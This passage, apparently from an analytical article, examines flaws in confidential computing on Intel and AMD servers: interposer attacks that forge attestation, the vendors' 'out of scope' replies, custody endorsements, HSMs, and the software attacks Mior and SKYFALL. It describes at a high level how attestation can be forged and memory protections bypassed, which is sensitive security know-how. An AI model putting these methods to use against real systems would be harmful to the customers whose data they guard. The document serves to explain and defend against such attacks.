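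The attacker still has to get a customer to connect to the fake machine. In a blockchain network open to everyone, the attacker can do this by joining. A cloud provider's insider may be able to redirect traffic inside the network. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden suggests that outsiders may be able to redirect it too. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), Sardar's team tested seven methods of tying an attestation report to an encrypted connection. None of them let a client be sure that the machine it had verified was the one receiving its data. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp users.

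Chip makers can revoke a stolen key once they know about it, but they may never find out, because the machine it came from keeps working and an attacker who extracts a key in private has no reason to report it.

### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD responded to these attacks much as AMD had responded to the optical attacks on its 7-series FPGAs. In its response to Battering RAM and WireTap, Intel (2025) pointed to a paper it had published in 2021. It said it would not register a vulnerability because its memory encryption gives "limited confidentiality protection, and no integrity or anti-replay protection" against physical attackers. Intel added that customers should understand how well the platforms they rely on are physically protected. It kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD announced no fix for SEV-SNP in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*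 (2025), and gave the same answer to a related report in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

Intel recommended cryptographic integrity, an optional mode on some of its newer processors, against attacks like Battering RAM. DDRop tested this advice and found that the mode would stop an attacker from putting someone else's VM into debug mode, but that the forged measurement still works. A customer who turns the mode on therefore protects a VM that is already running on a genuine machine, but can still be lured to a fake one.

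Chip makers sometimes fix flaws that attackers need physical access to exploit. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes one such flaw. AMD considers the attack outside its threat model but released fixes in December 2025, probably because firmware could correct the flaw. However, Chuang and colleagues report Intel's view that no update can change the memory encryption circuit in existing chips, so those processors will stay vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

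Schneier objects to excluding physical attacks, writing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Chuang and colleagues describe a mismatch between the chip makers' assumptions and their customers' plans. Intel and AMD designed server TEEs on the assumption that the operator takes care of physical security, but many customers use them so that they don't have to rely on the operator. The chip makers documented this limit in advance, which is a good defence of their honesty, but it doesn't help a provider that promises customers that even it can't read their data.

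The gap has an economic cause. Intel's early SGX, on PC processors, changed the encryption with every write and detected when current data had been replaced with an older copy, but it protected at most 512 MB. To protect 1 TB on a server, Intel dropped both features. At the 27 percent overhead calculated earlier for counters, tags and a tree, protecting 1 TB fully would take another 270 GB of memory and slow the server down.

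### Is a good provider's perimeter enough?

For many customers, a guarded building is probably enough protection. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. The Ritual employee, who is otherwise critical of the providers, accepts that an interposer attack there would be conspicuous. Someone has to bring in the equipment, fit it to a live server and collect the results, and each step involves people who might talk. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for countering such attacks, also treats machines in guarded data centres as harder targets.

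Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google before leaving for Apple, goes further in remarks quoted in the post. She calls removing the host from the list of trusted parties a bad threat model, because no layer of security is perfect. She sees the real purpose as "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". A provider that ordered its staff to steal from customers would risk losing a business worth billions if any employee involved spoke out.

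A TEE prevents an administrator with the right password from reading a customer's data from home. The administrator would also have to visit the server and use an interposer. That protection is enough for a retailer forecasting its stock levels.

But this argument still relies on the customer trusting the provider. It is weakest for customers with the most to lose. A government ministry may worry about the laws of the country where the provider is based, and whistleblowers are little protection against a lawful order. An AI company may be renting servers from a competitor. The argument also depends on the reputation and resources of three or four giant firms, so it gives no reason to trust a small host with rented racks, and very little reason to trust a server in the back room of a shop.

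### What providers would gain

A cloud provider that could protect data from its own technicians would have something new to sell to hospitals, banks and governments, which keep some data on their own premises because no contract can assure them that a provider won't look at it. SC Media notes that supporters present confidential computing as a key technology for Europe's plans for a sovereign cloud, which depend on keeping foreign companies and governments out of the data. But confidential computing is hard to sell to buyers who have read that $159 of parts can defeat it.

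Providers would also have less to fear from their own staff. Take a company with 500 technicians who can reach the racks, and let the chance that someone bribes or threatens a given technician into an attack be one in 10,000 per year (invented figures). The chance of at least one such attack in a year is

1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about one every 20 years, for a company whose customers expect none. Hardware that a lone technician can't defeat would lower this figure, and it would protect the technicians too, since nobody gains by threatening a person who can't deliver. The same applies to legal demands. A provider that can't read the data can truthfully tell a court so, although a court might then order it to change its systems.

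Tamper response may suit a data centre better than it suits most edge products. If a server erases its keys by mistake, the provider can restart the customer's VM on another server, and a technician is already in the building to inspect the first one. But a sealed enclosure would complicate maintenance. Operators routinely replace failed memory modules, and a job that now takes a few minutes would become a procedure requiring witnesses and new keys. The enclosure would also make it harder to cool AI servers, which give off a lot of heat.

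Few servers have such enclosures today, but some components are starting to include physical protection. AMD lists data-centre networking among the uses of Versal TR, its chip with a protective second die.

### Roots of trust and security modules

The large providers already act as though guarding their buildings isn't enough, at least to protect their own keys. In 2017 Google announced Titan, its own security chip, which it uses to verify a server's firmware before the machine starts. Amazon's servers have a comparable chip as part of its Nitro system. In 2022 AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia published Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into their server processors.

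These chips mainly protect against tampering in the supply chain. If someone alters a server's firmware at any point before it arrives, the server fails the check. An interposer doesn't change the firmware, so a server with one still passes, as does a camera with a probe attached.

Cloud providers have some of the best-guarded buildings in the world, but they still buy tamper-responding devices, called hardware security modules (HSMs), to protect the most valuable keys. An HSM stores keys and uses them internally, so other computers can have it sign or decrypt data without receiving the key. Providers rent HSMs out as a service, commonly certified to FIPS Level 3, which means that opening the cover erases the keys. Microsoft announced in 2024 that it would put a small security module of its own design in every new server.

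An HSM alone can't make confidential computing secure, however. Many customers keep the key to their model in an HSM and release it only to a VM with a valid attestation report. If an attacker forges the report, the HSM releases the key as configured, and the attacker never has to open the HSM.

A customer could ask for the whole computation to run inside an HSM, but HSMs have far too little computing power and memory to run a large model. Confidential computing is meant to protect a terabyte of data, far more than the few hundred bits that an HSM protects extremely well.

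### Proving where a machine is

After TEE.fail, several projects set out to add the missing information about custody. In the simplest method, the customer lists processors known to be in a safe place and refuses to send secrets to any other. An attacker with a server in a basement then gets no secrets, however good the forged report, unless they can also extract a key from one of the listed machines. The drawback is that a VM can no longer start on whichever server is free.

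A provider can spare its customers this work by signing a statement that a machine is its own. The three largest differ in how far they do so, according to the Ritual employee's post:

| Provider | Signed statement of custody | Limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon (Nitro) | Yes, in the attestation itself | No protection from an Amazon insider with physical access |
| Microsoft (Azure) | Yes, through a certificate chain | The chip's report covers Microsoft's intermediate software, not the customer's |
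| Google | Not for ordinary confidential VMs | A separate service provides one, but only for packaged applications |

The post is undated, and its author expected Google to link its VMs' reports to its own machines soon, so this row may be out of date. The author also works for a company that depends on these services and would like them to change, but criticizes all three.

Intel has published a common format for such statements, called Platform Ownership Endorsement. An operator signs the identity number of a processor it controls, and a customer can check that signature alongside Intel's. If the operator resets the processor, the number changes and old endorsements become useless, which would help when a provider sells used servers. With this format, smaller hosting companies could vouch for their machines on the same terms as Amazon. According to the post, the tools are not yet available,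 and its author knows of no equivalent for AMD's chips. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations issue endorsements that would work across different makers' TEEs.

Witnesses from Proof of Cloud, an alliance of blockchain companies, verify in person that a given processor is in a given provider's possession, without needing the operator's signature. This is slow and can't scale to a provider with a million servers. A more automatic version, based on the paper *Proof of Cloud* (2025), would use a trusted platform module to link the processor's identity to the machine it runs in, but the alliance hasn't deployed it.

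All of these methods let a customer confirm that a machine is in a guarded building, which protects against an attacker who keeps one in a basement. A technician inside the building can still fit an interposer to a properly endorsed server, and a government can still order the provider to do so. The blockchain networks seem to have accepted these remaining risks. Every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already vetted its operators or began to.

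### What a sealed server would not fix

In November 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed an attack on SEV-SNP that doesn't require tampering with the server's hardware. XCA's *Mior* (2026) presents it as software-only. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the server), and the server must have an ordinary expansion card, such as the graphics card already in an AI server.

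SEV-SNP depends on a table that records which VM owns each page of memory. A security processor on the chip fills in this table at start-up. The researchers changed the routing inside the chip so that some of these writes went to a graphics card instead of main memory. They believe the security processor reads the values back to check them, and the card could return the correct values. Start-up finished without an error, but part of the real table was never filled in, including the entry that protects the table itself.

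The hypervisor could then change the protections freely. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the team turned on debugging for a VM configured to forbid it, then read and wrote its memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, the team gave a malicious VM the measurement of a harmless one, so its attestation reports described the wrong software. DDRop used a circuit board to achieve nearly the same two results on Intel's chips.

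A wire mesh around the server would not have detected any of this. Proof of location would not have helped either, since the attack works on a genuine machine in its proper place. The team tested only one processor. It thinks two older generations may also be affected but didn't test them.

*SKYFALL*, a second attack announced the same week as Mior, recovers data that a VM has left in the processor's cache. Its discoverers used it to obtain a disk-encryption key from a test VM. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on an older generation of AMD server chips that extracts the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. WireTap and TEE.fail used an interposer to extract the same kind of secret from Intel's chips.

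The measures available to a provider therefore cover different attacks:

| Attack | Tamper-responding enclosure | Proof of location | Firmware update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interposer on a server in a basement | No, the attacker chooses the server | Yes | No |
| Interposer fitted by an insider | Yes | No | No |
| Memory module modified before delivery | Only if the maker seals the server first | No | No |
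| Mior | No | No | Yes |

AMD excludes physical attackers from SEV-SNP's threat model but includes a hostile BIOS, so it treated Mior as a flaw to fix. It lists new security firmware dated 12 August 2026 and planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware in December. Customers can often check that a provider has installed such updates. For an earlier routing flaw, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the version numbers that a patched processor includes in its attestation reports, and a customer can refuse to send secrets to a machine whose report contains a lower number. But this check depends on the signing key staying secret, and an attacker who has extracted a chip's root seed can presumably sign a report with any version number.
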